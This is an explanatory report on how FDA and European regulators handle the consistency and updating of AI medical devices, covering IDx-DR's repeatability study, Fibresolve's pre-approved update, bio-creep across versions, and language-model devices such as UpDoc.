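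This produced 240 sets of photographs. The program rejected five sets, all from one person, and the analysis left them out. Of the other 235 answers, 234 matched the program's usual answer for the same patient. The exception came from a patient whom the program cleared nine times and flagged once.

FDA reports this as 99.6% agreement, but the 235 answers came from only 24 people. One of the 24 (4%) received conflicting diagnoses, and with so few people the true share could be as high as 21%. If "too poor to use" counts as a result, two of the 24 got results that varied, because the person with five rejected sets also did not get the same result every time.

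The stability of the results also depends on which 24 people were tested. Almost any program would give stable answers for a group whose retinas were all either perfectly healthy or badly damaged. FDA's summary divides the 24 only into those with and without the disease, so readers cannot tell how many were borderline.

FDA's regulation for retinal software requires clinical data evaluating how the output varies with the user and the camera, but it sets no maximum for that variation.

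### Why a second photograph can change the answer

IDx-DR was locked during the trial, although the regulation describes retinal software as having an "adaptive algorithm". A locked program with no random step gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image file. A second photograph of the same eye is a different file. It may be slightly off-center or less sharp, or the patient may have blinked.

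IDx-DR uses separate detectors to find signs of damage such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another component combines their outputs into a single disease level and compares it with a fixed threshold. If a faint bulge is clear in one photograph and blurred in the next, the disease level changes slightly. This doesn't affect the result for most patients, but it can change the result for a patient near the threshold.

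To calculate the size of this effect, suppose a hypothetical program reports disease whenever its score is above 0.50, and repeated photographs of one patient give normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 0.05. If *p* is the chance of a positive result, the chance that two sessions disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*).

| Patient's average score | Chance of a positive result | Chance that two sessions disagree |
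|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| 0.60 | 98% | 4% |
| 0.55 | 84% | 27% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

Moving the threshold would only change which patients have unstable results. Averaging the scores from several sets of photographs would reduce the number of these patients, but would mean more work for the clinic. Referring everyone whose score falls in a band around the threshold would also reduce the number, but would mean more work for the specialist.

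The AEYE-DS trial gives some idea of how many real patients are near a threshold. Innolitics reports a sensitivity of 92.98% and a specificity of 91.36% with one photograph per eye, and 94.74% and 88.64% with two. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of patients if both analyses covered the same 57 people with the disease and 405 without. In that case, the extra photograph changed the result for at least 12 of 462 people, or 2.6%. The patients' eyes had not changed, although a second photograph can show a different part of the retina.

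IDx-DR rarely made the errors that could do the most harm. It flagged every patient at level 43 or above on the severity scale. The 25 patients it missed were all in or near the mildest band that counted as disease, though one had macular oedema visible in the photographs. For patients in that band without oedema, professional guidelines recommend closer follow-up, not immediate treatment, so an inconsistent result is less dangerous for them than for a patient close to losing sight.

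FDA also reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so later screenings would give the program more chances to find a case it had missed. But the precision study found that answers hardly ever changed, which suggests that a program that misses a patient today will usually miss the same patient tomorrow. A screening a year later would then help mainly if the disease had become more visible. If the program instead missed patients with the disease at random, 12.6% of the time, two screenings would both miss only 1.6% of them.

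### FDA's draft guidance for all AI-enabled devices

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance would apply several of these expectations to every AI-enabled device. It recommends that a device's labelling give a confidence interval with every performance estimate and separate results for important subgroups, including by sex, age, race, disease severity, site and equipment. If users can adjust the threshold, the labelling should describe performance at each setting.

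FDA also wants information about the uncertainty of a device's outputs, because reviewers need it to interpret those outputs. The draft guidance is weaker on precision studies than the retinal regulation. Where no rule for the device type requires a repeatability or reproducibility study, FDA writes in the draft that one "can still help" and asks for an evaluation when feasible and appropriate. Since guidance is not binding, a manufacturer of another kind of diagnostic software could apply without such a study.

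The draft does improve on the IDx-DR study by suggesting that manufacturers calculate the standard deviation of the model's continuous score for each patient. IDx analyzed only the yes-or-no answers, which cannot show whether a patient who got the same answer ten times was far from the threshold or stayed on one side of it by chance. With the standard deviation and the scores of the 819 trial patients, IDx could have estimated how many of them would get a different answer from new photographs.

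FDA has been slow to finish this document. It appeared only on the lower-priority list in FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. In October 2026, the agency moved it to the top-priority list for the following twelve months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). No final version appears to have come out by early December, so the January 2025 text remains the best guide to FDA's thinking. The final version may be retitled, because FDA now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its policy documents, according to RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as 'super intelligence' going forward*.

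### Subgroups and routine screening

Abràmoff and colleagues also tested whether sensitivity varied by age, sex, race or clinic, and found no significant effect. But the trial had only 198 patients with the disease, so it could have detected only large differences. If 28% of them were Black, as in the analysed group as a whole, sensitivity among those 55 or so patients would have had to differ from sensitivity among the rest by roughly ten percentage points to reach statistical significance. The analysis included only 12 Asian patients, with or without the disease.

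The trial did find one difference in specificity, which was higher in patients over 65. This is probably because a membrane in younger people's eyes reflects more light, and the program can misclassify the reflections as fatty deposits.

The analysis also left out a larger share of Black patients (34 of 265, or 13%) than white patients (34 of 557, or 6%). The paper reports no significant difference by race between analysed and excluded patients, but comparing these two shares directly gives a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. Clouding of the lens was also more common among excluded patients (48%) than analysed patients (10%). Some excluded patients lacked a reading-centre grading, so the program's quality check did not cause all of the exclusions. Still, subgroup results that cover only analysed patients cannot show whether one group gets no result more often than another.

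The draft guidance would do little for small subgroups. FDA asks manufacturers to include reasonable numbers of patients from each subgroup, but requires a statistically adequate sample only when the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that group.

Studies of routine screening are larger than premarket trials. Heydon and colleagues tested another program, EyeArt, on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England and found a sensitivity of 95.7% for retinopathy that needed referral, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. In *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues (2019) ran the program on photographs from 101,710 consecutive visits to 404 US clinics. Several of these researchers worked for EyeArt's manufacturer. Samples this large can reveal poor results for a group that makes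 up a few percent of patients, if the researchers report that group separately.

Results also depend on where the patients come from. Innolitics reports that in the trial behind EyeArt's 2020 clearance, specificity ranged from 85.2% to 92.0% across groups of participants from primary care and eye clinics. Equipment can matter too, and FDA authorised IDx-DR for a single camera model. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial that the manufacturer ran at eight clinics for a version designed for a handheld camera, which takes one lower-contrast picture per eye.

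Large studies of routine screening are more useful for addressing the objection about subgroups than the one about unstable results. A screening visit normally produces one usable set of photographs and one result, so even 100,000 visits do not show how often a second set would have changed the result. Clinics could measure this by photographing a small sample of patients twice, and specialists would not need to grade the pictures.

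## Pre-approved updates to a lung-disease classifier

IDx-DR stayed the same throughout its trial, so only new photographs could change a patient's result. Updating a program can change the result for the same image, as happened with Fibresolve, which reads chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. FDA authorised the first version in 2024 as an aid to diagnosis before invasive tests such as a biopsy. In July 2026, researchers from two universities and the manufacturer, IMVARIA, published results for a second version.

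IMVARIA did not need a new FDA application for version 2, because FDA had authorised a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with version 1. The plan set out the permitted changes and the tests that an updated version had to pass. A PCCP therefore limits how much performance may change between versions, and the manufacturer itself checks that the product stays within the limit.

### Section 515C and the parts of a plan

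A manufacturer normally has to apply to FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Congress created an exception in December 2022 by adding section 515C (*§ 360e–4* in the U.S. Code) to the federal law on medical devices. A manufacturer can now make a change without a new application if the change is consistent with a plan FDA has already authorised. The exception covers the 510(k) route and premarket approval, the stricter route for high-risk devices. FDA also authorises plans through De Novo classification, the route for new kinds of device, which IMVARIA used for Fibresolve.

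FDA may authorise a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the changes, so a company cannot get a weak product onto the market by promising to improve it. FDA can also set performance requirements for the changes and require the manufacturer to give notice if a changed device does not work as intended. The law itself sets no numerical limit on how much performance may fall.

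FDA's current guidance for AI products is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Like the December 2024 version, it recommends a plan with three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August text also explains when a change still needs a new application. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers do not need to have a plan.

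The description of modifications lists each planned change. In the 2024 text, FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These might include retraining the model on more data, accepting images from another make of scanner, or adding an input such as the patient's age. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the product, whether software or people will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The changes must keep the product within its intended use.

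The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against acceptance criteria and release the update. If a new version fails the criteria, the manufacturer must record the failure and withhold the change. It may test again only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable when a batch of test files was corrupt, for example, but each retest also makes a bad version more likely to pass. A version with a 5% chance of wrongly passing one test has almost a 10% chance of passing at least one of two independent tests.

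The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together, because changes that are harmless separately can cause harm when combined. For example, a manufacturer might retrain a model on images from its old scanners and, in a separate update, approve a new scanner tested only with the original model.

### The patient monitor and the ventilator

One of FDA's hypothetical examples of the protocol is intensive-care software that analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The plan requires a statistically significant fall in the false-alarm rate and requires sensitivity to stay within a preset non-inferiority margin of the original device's.

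The manufacturer has to meet both criteria because it could meet the first by making the monitor less sensitive. FDA uses letters instead of numbers for the original version's sensitivity and the margin. If they are 90% and 3 percentage points, the lower confidence bound for the new version has to be above 87%. If the new version also detects 90% of episodes in testing, and we treat the original 90% as exact, the manufacturer needs about 270 episodes of instability to pass at one-sided 95% confidence. Patients who stay stable don't count toward the 270.

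FDA's second hypothetical product recommends ventilator settings, which a clinician then enters into the machine. The manufacturer wants to retrain it for patients with a particular condition, for whom it previously had too little data. The goal is to reduce the variability of the recommended tidal volume (the amount of air in each breath) and minute volume (the amount delivered per minute) to ±*x*%. This is the only one of FDA's six examples that directly limits output variability.

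FDA does not say what the ±*x*% measures. It could be the spread of repeated recommendations for one patient, the spread across similar patients, or the distance from an ideal setting. FDA also does not say what share of cases must fall within the limit. If *x* is 5 and the average recommendation for a patient is 400 ml per breath, the permitted range is 380 to 420 ml. If repeated recommendations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 ml, about 95% of them fall in that range. The software would then pass a rule that required 90% of recommendations to be in the range, but fail one that required 99%.

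Software that recommended 600 ml for everyone would have no variability, but its settings could still be unsafe. In FDA's example, the manufacturer therefore also checks the new recommendations against patient outcomes and has to meet criteria for adverse events.

The ventilator update also differs between hospitals, because the manufacturer installs it only where it applies and tunes it to each site. Recommendations could become more consistent within each hospital, but the same patient could get different settings at two hospitals. FDA asks manufacturers to explain which local conditions justify a local change and to describe site-specific versions in the labelling, but it does not ask them to limit differences between sites.

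### What ends the plan's protection

A change is exempt from a new application only if the plan describes it and the manufacturer follows the protocol. In one version of the ventilator example, the manufacturer makes exactly the change it planned but has to use a reference standard other than the one in the protocol. The manufacturer therefore needs a new application, even though FDA does not assume the new standard is worse.

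In the patient-monitor example, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. Its sensitivity and false-alarm rate have not worsened, but the manufacturer cannot advertise the new ability under the plan because the protocol does not test predictions. FDA sets similar limits for a skin-lesion program. The manufacturer may add smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications, but it may not add a heat-sensing camera or offer the program directly to patients.

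According to FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers, a manufacturer that departs from its plan must follow the ordinary rules on device changes, which usually require a new application. A company that releases a significant change without following its plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can seek a court order or seize the product. Declining to make a planned change is not a violation.

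Manufacturers generally cannot loosen the plan themselves, since FDA expects most changes to a plan to need a new application. FDA also authorises a plan for a particular version of the device, so a manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan has to apply for authorisation of the new version and have the plan authorised again.

### How Fibresolve version 2 passed

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the update. Version 1 used a neural network that analysed only the CT scan. Version 2 combines that network with a second one that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If any of these three inputs is missing, the program uses version 1.

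The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients from two US centres. Specialists had diagnosed each patient in a joint discussion, with surgical tissue available for 94.7% of them. Of the 300, 83 had IPF and 217 had other lung diseases.

The plan required version 2 to meet the same fixed goals as version 1, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Version 2 also had to be non-inferior to version 1 on each measure, with a margin of 10 percentage points.

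| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) | Fixed goal | Lowest value within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) | Above 30% | 31.0% |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) | Above 80% | 76.6% |

Version 2 passed all four tests. The intervals for both differences include zero, so the study shows that version 2 is not much worse than version 1, but not that it is better.

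A sensitivity goal of 30% would be far too low for a screening program such as IDx-DR, but Fibresolve supplements the usual tests. A correct positive result may spare a patient a surgical biopsy, while a patient whom the program misses can still have those tests. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues compare Fibresolve with a biopsy taken through the airways, which they report gives a diagnosis in 36.1% of cases.

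The last two columns of the table show which limit matters more for each measure. The margin alone would allow sensitivity to fall from 41% to about 31%, which means finding about 26 of the 83 patients with IPF instead of 34. The fixed goal of 30% adds almost no further restriction. For specificity, the margin alone would allow a fall to 76.6%, but the fixed goal of 80% is stricter. Without that goal, the plan would have allowed about seven more false positives among the 217 patients without IPF.

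These figures are the true performance that the rule tolerates. A version has to do better than that in testing because its confidence bound must stay within the margin. By a simple calculation, if version 2 had made no new detections, it could have missed at most four of the 34 patients whom version 1 had found and still passed.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that the plan based the size of the margin on the lower confidence bound of version 1's performance in the original trial. For sensitivity, that bound is 31.0%, exactly 10 points below the estimate. This is a weak justification, because the bound depends on how many patients the trial had. With four times as many patients and the same result, the bound would have been only about 5 points below the estimate, while a smaller trial would have supported a looser margin. The size of the trial doesn't change the harm to a patient whom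 the new version misses. For specificity, the bound was only 5 points below the estimate, yet the plan used the same 10-point margin.

### Ten changed answers

The two versions agreed on 96.7% of the 300 patients, so ten patients got a different answer after the update. According to the published totals, version 2 found three more of the patients with IPF and wrongly flagged three fewer of the patients without it, a net gain of six correct answers. Eight of the ten changes must therefore have been corrections, and two were new errors.

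The paper also reports a statistical test of whether one version flagged more patients than the other. The *p*-value was 1.00 because each version flagged 63 patients, but this doesn't show that the versions were equally accurate. When they disagreed, one was correct eight times and the other twice. Two equally accurate versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time by chance (*p* ≈ 0.11).

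The two versions were guaranteed to agree on 29 of the 300 patients, because the breathing measurement was missing and version 2 ran version 1 instead. Eight of those 29 had IPF. If the new model had lost 11 points of sensitivity among the other 75 patients with IPF, the loss across all 83 would have been only 9.9 points. The combined figure describes the product fairly if the measurement is missing in hospitals as often as it was in the study, but a hospital that always records it would see the new model's full effect.

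The choice of scans also affected the result. Fibresolve is meant for thin-slice diagnostic scans, which 137 of the patients had. Among them, version 2 had a higher sensitivity (57.5%) but a lower specificity (84.5%). If the fixed goals had applied to this group alone, version 2 would have missed the specificity goal because its one-sided lower bound is about 78%, and version 1 would have missed it too.

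### Testing again on the original patients

All 300 patients came from the trial that supported version 1's authorisation. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues list this as a limitation and call the study a paired validation, not an independent one. Using the same patients for both versions keeps the comparison fair and costs far less than a new trial. The researchers also report that neither version was trained on these patients' data.

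The danger grows each time the test data is reused. Suppose a company develops 20 new versions that are all as good as the old one, tests each on the same 300 patients and submits the one that scores best. If each disagreed with the old version about as often as version 2 did, the submitted version would appear about 5 percentage points more sensitive by chance. IMVARIA reports a single planned modification, so this is not a criticism of its result, but regulators have reason to find out how many candidates a company has tried. FDA asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will prevent developers from learning too much about it, but does not limit the number of uses.

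Old test data can also stop resembling current patients. Registries and studies collected the trial's cases between 2005 and 2018, so the newest were about eight years old when the version 2 results appeared. FDA asks how a manufacturer will supplement or replace older data as patients and medical practice change. Testing on old scans can show that version 2 matches version 1 on those scans, but not whether both have become less accurate on new ones.

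### How small losses accumulate

A limit that works for one update may fail over a series of them. This problem is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last. The problem is greater for software because companies can update software far more often than drugs. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied bio-creep in software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* by simulating a company that repeatedly proposes new versions.

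In the simulations, a new version was acceptable if sensitivity or specificity rose and neither fell by more than 5 points. Requiring an improvement prevents a company from changing a product merely to extend a patent or make it harder for competitors to compare their products with it. Fibresolve version 2 would not have passed this stricter rule, because neither of its gains was statistically significant.

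One simulated company submitted versions that each lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, switching the two measures each time. The table shows the true performance, ignoring testing error and assuming that the company releases every version.

| Update | Sensitivity compared with original | Specificity compared with original | Acceptable compared with last version? | Acceptable compared with original? |
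|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 points | +1.25 points | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | −1.25 | −1.25 | Yes | No |
| 3 | −3.75 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | −2.5 | −2.5 | Yes | No |
| 10 | −6.25 | −6.25 | Yes | No |
| 20 | −12.5 | −12.5 | Yes | No |

Feng and colleagues found that performance consistently deteriorated when the approval policy compared each version only with the last approved one. Comparing each version with the original would have stopped this sequence at the second update, when both measures were lower than at the start.

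Comparing new versions only with the original has a different weakness. Once a product has improved a great deal, a version much worse than the current one can still beat the original. In a second simulation, the proposed versions improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately worsened and improved. The policy that compared versions only with the original did worst, performing much like a policy that approved everything.

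In the 2024 text, FDA asks manufacturers to compare a new version with both the original and the last modified version. This prevents sensitivity from falling more than one margin below the original, but it does not preserve improvements. Suppose a product starts with a sensitivity of 80% and updates raise it to 90%. With a 5-point margin for both comparisons, later versions could lose 2 points at a time until sensitivity approached 75%. Every version would pass, even though the last would be almost 15 points less sensitive than the best.

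Feng and colleagues address this by comparing each candidate with every version approved so far. Testing error also accumulates, even when no margin is involved. If a company submits 20 unacceptable versions and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. One of their policies therefore limits the average number of bad approvals in a moving window of time. In the simulations the limit was 0.2 in a window of 15 rounds, which leaves each test a little over a 1% chance of error if the company submits a version every round. The policy controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates.

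This protection depends on a constant patient population. *Approval policies* assumes one, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that the earlier error guarantee holds only if all the data come from one unchanging distribution. If a hospital begins to treat older patients, the version that did best last year may no longer be the best.

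Software can detect some of these shifts. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) tested a system that compares the distribution of incoming patient data with earlier data. Given batches of at least 500 patients, it always distinguished patients at a second hospital from those at the first, without false alarms. It cannot detect a change in how the measurements relate to the disease, which could reduce accuracy even if the measurements looked the same.

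AEGIS also compares new versions with a fixed reference. In a trial on sepsis prediction, version 0 had a sensitivity of 72.3%, and the system was set to reject any version below a safety floor of 65%. It sent a later version with 70.2% for clinical review because sensitivity had fallen by more than the permitted 1.5 points. In the next round, however, it approved a version with 69.7%.

Fixed goals prevent creep more simply, because they stay the same when the product changes. If Fibresolve's plan had only the 10-point margin, measured each time from the latest version, sensitivity could fall from 41% to 31% and then to 21%. The fixed goal of 30% would prevent the second fall. It would do little to prevent the first, because IMVARIA set the goal so far below version 1's performance.

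Section 515C limits how far small declines in performance can accumulate from one product to the next. A competitor applying through the 510(k) route must compare its device with the version FDA originally authorised, not one changed under a plan. But once FDA clears the changed version in a later application, that version can serve as the comparator. FDA does not intend to review the earlier changes again at that point, though it wants a summary of the device's current performance. If reviewers accept a somewhat worse device as the new baseline, further declines can accumulate from there.

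### Few plans and no known continuous learner

Most manufacturers do not use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues examined FDA databases for 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised in those years (5.4%). They looked for four elements in each plan: a list of modifications, a protocol, a plan for notifying users and an impact assessment. They found all four in 31 of the 43 plans (72%).

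The other twelve plans may also contain impact assessments that outsiders cannot see, because manufacturers can keep trade secrets out of FDA's public summaries. As a result, doctors and researchers often cannot check what a manufacturer may change. Even the protocol, which contains the pass marks, was missing from the public record for 17% of the plans.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say its causes remain unidentified. One likely cause is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can specify years ahead, so it is of little use to a company that does not yet know what its next model will look like.

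Plans could in principle cover adaptive software, which keeps learning after release. FDA says it will consider plans in which software changes itself automatically, and suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may change. However, FDA digital health official Jessica Paulsen told an advisory committee in November 2024 that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported. In October 2026, Afdideh and colleagues still described AI devices on the market as "generally locked" after authorisation. FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, but it does not appear to have announced the authorisation of an adaptive one.

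The work on bio-creep helps explain why continuous learning is difficult to authorise. Software that updated itself daily would need 365 tests a year. If each update made the software unacceptable and each test had a 5% chance of missing this, about 18 bad updates would pass. Stricter tests would reduce that number, but they would need more patients with a confirmed diagnosis, which can take months for a disease such as IPF. The median time from first assessment to final diagnosis in the Fibresolve cohort was 213 days.

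### Predetermined changes in Europe and the UK

The EU's AI Act contains a similar exception. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) explains that the Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider has determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation. A company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties.

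This exception is of limited use for medical devices because they must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, under which an update may count as a significant change and require a new, separate assessment. Afdideh and colleagues conclude that EU law does not yet have an equivalent of the American plan, and that the meaning of "substantial modification" remains unclear. In July 2026, the EU also adopted an amending regulation that delayed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to August 2028.

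In December 2025, the European Commission proposed to close the gap with a reform of the device regulation that would let manufacturers submit a PCCP with their application and later make the changes it describes without a new authorisation. The European Parliament was still working on amendments in August 2026, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026). Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the medical device maker Philips, welcome the plans but object that developers of innovative AI often cannot anticipate the changes they will need, and that software which learns continuously would still not fit. They want the EU to specify what evidence and monitoring it would require for changes outside a plan.

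Neither American nor European rules set a general limit on how much worse an update may perform. Afdideh and colleagues regard this as a gap in both systems, because manufacturers must choose their own thresholds for accepting or withdrawing a version. A single limit for all devices would make little sense, since a 10-point loss of sensitivity matters more in an intensive-care alarm than in Fibresolve. Regulators could instead require each manufacturer to justify its margin by the harm that missed cases would cause. The published account of Fibresolve's margin does not include such a justification.

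In October 2023, the UK's MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published five principles for these plans. A plan should be limited in scope, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent and designed for the product's whole life. The principles have no legal force of their own, so a manufacturer can use them to design a plan but still needs any assessment that UK device law requires.

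## Medical devices built on language models

Fibresolve reports one of two answers, so its developers could count exactly how many patients got a different answer after the update. A device built on a language model writes sentences. Two runs often give the same advice in different words, but changing a single word can also change the treatment. Before anyone can limit the variability of such a device, they have to decide when two texts count as the same answer.

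### When two answers are equivalent

Random sampling, batching and unannounced updates can all change a language model's answer to an identical question. Conversation adds to these effects because each reply becomes part of the input for the next. If the model asks about chest pain first in one run and about medicines first in another, the patient volunteers different facts, and the two conversations diverge. If each reply has a 5% chance of materially changing the course of the conversation, about 26% of conversations will have changed course at least once after six replies.

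Most differences in wording are harmless. "Take 10 units of insulin at bedtime" and "Before you go to sleep, inject ten units of insulin" are clinically equivalent because the patient would do the same thing after reading either. "Take 18 units of insulin at bedtime" could put the same patient in hospital, yet it shares six of its seven words with the first instruction, while the harmless paraphrase shares only three. A test that measured consistency by comparing words would therefore rate the dangerous instruction as more consistent with the first than the paraphrase is.

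Testers can instead compare what the patient would do after reading each answer. For each question, clinicians list the details that affect care, such as the drug, dose, timing, how urgently to seek help and any required warning, and testers compare only those details across runs. The choice of details matters a great deal, as it did in the medical-records experiment by Bellibatlu and colleagues. Omissions also have to count as differences, because an answer that recommends paracetamol but leaves out the daily maximum may still read well.

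Whether two answers are equivalent also depends on the patient. "Take ibuprofen if the pain continues" and "take a painkiller if the pain continues" are much the same advice for most people, but ibuprofen can harm someone with kidney disease. Clinicians therefore have to compare answers with a particular patient in mind, and they will sometimes disagree.

An average score can hide inconsistency in a program's answers. Two programs could both answer safely 95% of the time, but the first gives dangerous answers to the same five questions out of 100 on every run, while the second gives a dangerous answer to any question one time in twenty. A single run through the 100 questions would produce similar scores. Repeated runs would reveal the difference, and the manufacturer of the first program could then block or correct the five bad questions. Blocking particular questions would not fix the second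 program, because any question can get a dangerous answer. If ten patients ask it the same question, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them gets a dangerous answer.

### Too many conversations to test

*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes FDA as saying that the possible inputs and outputs may be too numerous for representative testing. IDx-DR accepts photographs from one camera and returns one of three results, whereas a program that advises on symptoms accepts whatever the patient types. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient make more than a million combinations, even without counting the different ways to phrase them, so a test of 1,000 conversations would cover fewer than one combination in a thousand.

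A random sample of 1,000 conversations from actual use would estimate the overall error rate quite well, however many inputs are possible, because the confidence bound depends on the size of the sample. But before launch, the manufacturer has no such conversations and must guess what patients will ask. Even a representative sample can miss a rare and dangerous combination. If one conversation in 5,000 involves it, a sample of 1,000 has about an 82% chance of missing it.

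### UpDoc and the insulin calculation

A manufacturer can avoid much of this problem by giving the language model less to do. One example is UpDoc, a program for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician uses a web portal to set the patient's insulin type, starting dose, maximum dose, glucose target and rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then uses a phone app to report glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by voice, text or manual entry. According to FDA's decision summary, the cloud software consists of a "Conversation Service" and a "Clinical Service", and it computes the insulin instruction from the clinician's settings.

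FDA does not mention a language model in the UpDoc summary. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* relies instead on a patent that describes a language model collecting information from the patient. In the patent's examples, a clinical algorithm determines the dose. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies seek FDA clearance, concludes that UpDoc is a conversational interface to a fixed clinical protocol.

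This design controls the dose calculation, but errors can still enter before or after it. Suppose, for example, that the clinician has told the program to add 2 units whenever the average of three morning readings is above 130 mg/dL. A patient who takes 20 units and reports 145, 150 and 155 will be due 22 units, however the model words its questions. If the patient instead says "one fifteen" on three mornings and the conversation service records 150 each time, the program applies the rule correctly but adds 2 units that the patient does not need. An error could also occur in the instruction to the patient, if the model words it itself instead of inserting the number into fixed text. In either case, the clinician's maximum dose would limit the harm, as a simple form of runtime assurance.

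One would therefore like to know how often the conversation service records the wrong number. FDA's summary contains no such figure. Under both non-clinical performance and clinical studies, the entry is "Not applicable". The evidence consisted of two other things:

- usability studies, in which patients and clinicians carried out the device's critical tasks;
- software documentation, including requirements, a risk analysis, cybersecurity measures and the results of verification and validation.

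FDA describes the software tests as comprehensive across anticipated scenarios, so they may well have covered misheard numbers, but the public cannot see what the tests were or how many the program passed. FDA also does not say how many people took part in the usability studies.

FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route by comparing it with d-Nav, an earlier insulin program. It found that the two had the same intended use, users and settings. It listed the insulins supported and a predetermined change control plan as differences, but not the conversational interface. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry classifies UpDoc as a drug dose calculator and shows that clearance took 85 days, from 29 September to 23 December 2025.

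The change plan has the strictest pass marks in this report. Every updated version must pass 100% of its software tests, data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, and the rate of wrong unit conversions must be zero. The insulin logic must remain deterministic. A few tests may be enough to check a unit conversion, which works identically each time, but they are not enough for speech transcription. Even 300 correct transcriptions in a row are compatible with an error rate of about 1%, so a 100% pass rate means little without the number of tests.

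The same plan lets UpDoc add voice commands and languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, and classes these as improvements to the user interface. A language model can be less accurate in one language than in another, so adding a language could affect accuracy as well as the interface if the model converses in it. FDA says there are six categories of permitted change but lists only five, and none of the five is a new conversation model.

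### Whether a generative device was already on the market

On 25 June 2026 UpDoc announced that FDA had cleared its product, which the company called the first software medical device with patient-facing language models. The law firm McGuireWoods connects that announcement with the clearance of December 2025. In August MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that most of the more than 1,000 AI devices FDA had authorised did not use generative AI. Even so, in September MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

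MedTech Dive's September article quotes UpDoc's chief executive, so the publication had not overlooked the company. The two statements most likely cover different sets of devices. FDA cleared a dose calculator, and the medical function it described publicly is the deterministic one. A count of devices that contain a language model would include UpDoc, but a count limited to devices whose generated text FDA has evaluated as the medical output could reasonably leave it out. A product can also be cleared without being widely used. UpDoc is therefore a precedent for using a language model as the interface to a conventional medical program, but a poor precedent for letting the model give the medical advice.

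### FDA's discussion paper

FDA took up that harder case on 18 August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions. On its web page for the paper, FDA says the document is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy, sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes. Guidance may be a long way off. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, followed it with an action plan in 2021 and took years more to produce the main guidance.

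FDA would first classify each function of a device by how independently the software acts and how severe the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The levels of independence are offering information, directing the user to do something, acting under supervision, and acting alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives FDA's examples.

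| | Lower consequence | Higher consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or directs the user | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" to a product's advice would not lower its rank on the first axis. FDA would also assess whole conversations, because one that begins with general information can end with an instruction. Functions for patients might rank higher on the second axis than the same functions for clinicians, because patients are less able to check an answer.

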